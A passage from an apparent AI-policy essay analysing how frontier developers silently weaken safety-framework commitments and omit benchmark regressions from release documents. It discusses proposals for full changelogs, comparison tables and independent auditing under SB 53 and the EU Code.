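| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| **Total** | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** |

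Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of material changes were "silent", includes the 134 whose topic the developer did mention. For 30% of material changes, the developer's account gave no hint of the change. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

In one example, Google DeepMind's danger threshold for a model that could speed up AI research was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The new version removed the figure and the dates, leaving "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In another example, OpenAI replaced its commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. Its 12-item changelog did not list the change.

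Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 revisions, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. In their accounts of the revisions, developers did not identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Clinical trial researchers similarly report favourable outcomes more fully than unfavourable ones. Developers may not have intended to hide bad news, since people writing announcements naturally concentrate on what they have added. Some of the weakened commitments may also have been impractical.

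The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions, while Claude models did much of the initial coding and all of the independent checks. No other person coded the changes. The coders often disagreed about whether a developer had fully identified a change or only mentioned its topic. This disagreement affects the 64% figure more than the 30% figure. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the figures fell to 49% and 20%.

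SB 53 already requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, and Zhu reports that the EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework changed. The 64% figure breaks down into 60% for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for later ones. There are too few revisions to read much into the rise, but they show no sign of improvement. A developer can satisfy either rule by explaining the general theme of a revision without listing each change.

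Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has published marked-up versions showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Zhu traced one of the marked-up revisions in full and found that the marked-up text showed all five material changes, while the accompanying changelogs omitted two.

A similar rule for release documents would require the developer to start from the previous release's results table. The developer would keep every benchmark in it and give scores for both models or explain why one is missing. This would expose most of the ways to hide a regression that depend on readers not having the old table.

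### What more disclosure would cost

The most obvious drawback is longer documents, and few people will read a card that already runs to 319 pages. But a comparison table would probably add only a few pages, and it could replace some existing text. STREAM reports that developers could meet many of its criteria in a few sentences, and provides a three-page template. A developer could put the regressions in a one-page summary and leave the details for specialists.

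Hazardous information is a harder problem, because details of a weapons test might help someone build a weapon. STREAM allows a developer to leave out these details if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement could work for regressions. The institute could confirm that Heron 2 was no more dangerous than Heron 1 on every test, or that it was worse on two of them, without describing any of the tests.

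Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as prompts that get better results from a model or private benchmarks that reveal what they are working on. SB 53 allows redactions to protect both trade secrets and security. A developer could abuse the trade secret exemption because it first decides what counts as secret. But it can usually report that a score fell on a private test without revealing how the test works.

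If only some developers comply, they may lose customers to those that don't. If two models are equally good, a developer that publishes every result will show some regressions, while a rival that publishes only its best results will show a larger gain and probably no regressions. Customers who don't know that the rival left results out will prefer its model. A voluntary standard makes this problem worse because it mainly attracts developers who were already candid, which is a good argument for a legal duty that covers everyone selling comparable models.

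A duty to publish every result would give developers a reason to skip tests they expect to go badly, so it would also need to require a minimum set of tests, including every safety test from the previous release. Developers should be free to run quick experiments during training without publishing each one, or they may stop looking for problems early enough to fix them. It would be sensible to apply the duty only to the version a developer intends to release, since customers need the results for that version.

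### Letting auditors see everything

An independent auditor with access to the company's test records could determine whether it had withheld regressions, which outsiders can only guess. The auditor would list every benchmark the developer had run on the final model, compare the scores with the predecessor's, and check which results appeared in the release documents. For Heron 3, the auditor might report that the developer ran 60 benchmarks, that scores fell on nine of them, and that only three of those falls appeared in the system card. Readers would then know that the developer had measured the other six regressions and left them out, rather than never having run the tests. The auditor wouldn't need to reveal any dangerous questions or private benchmarks.

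In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly for this kind of access. They say public disclosure alone can't establish trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Public information also rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already handle confidential information under strict terms, and Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors could do the same.

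Their proposal covers much more than SB 53. Besides deliberate misuse and information security, auditors would look at errors that harm users and at social problems such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. An audit could therefore cover an ordinary safety regression. Auditors would also choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's, and their conclusions would lapse when the system changed too much.

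Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading companies. At that level, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, a company determined to cheat could run a test outside its normal systems and never show the auditor the bad result.

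Auditors also have an incentive to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them, because a harsh report could lose them the next contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, limiting staff moves between auditors and the companies they audit, and finding other ways to fund audits. They also want a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the US. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, seven came from outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute), and all seven scored zero on disclosure of how the testers were chosen and paid. A zero means that this information is missing. It isn't evidence of a conflict of interest, but readers of an audit need the information to check for one.

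There may also be too few qualified auditors to keep up with releases that come weeks apart. A rushed audit could be worse than none if it certifies a misleading report. But checking that a results table is complete is much quicker than judging whether a model is safe, so auditors could check the table at every release and do the deeper safety review once or twice a year.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of the audit requirement among changes made to meet opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.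 Large developers now only have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, and they can comply by saying there were none.
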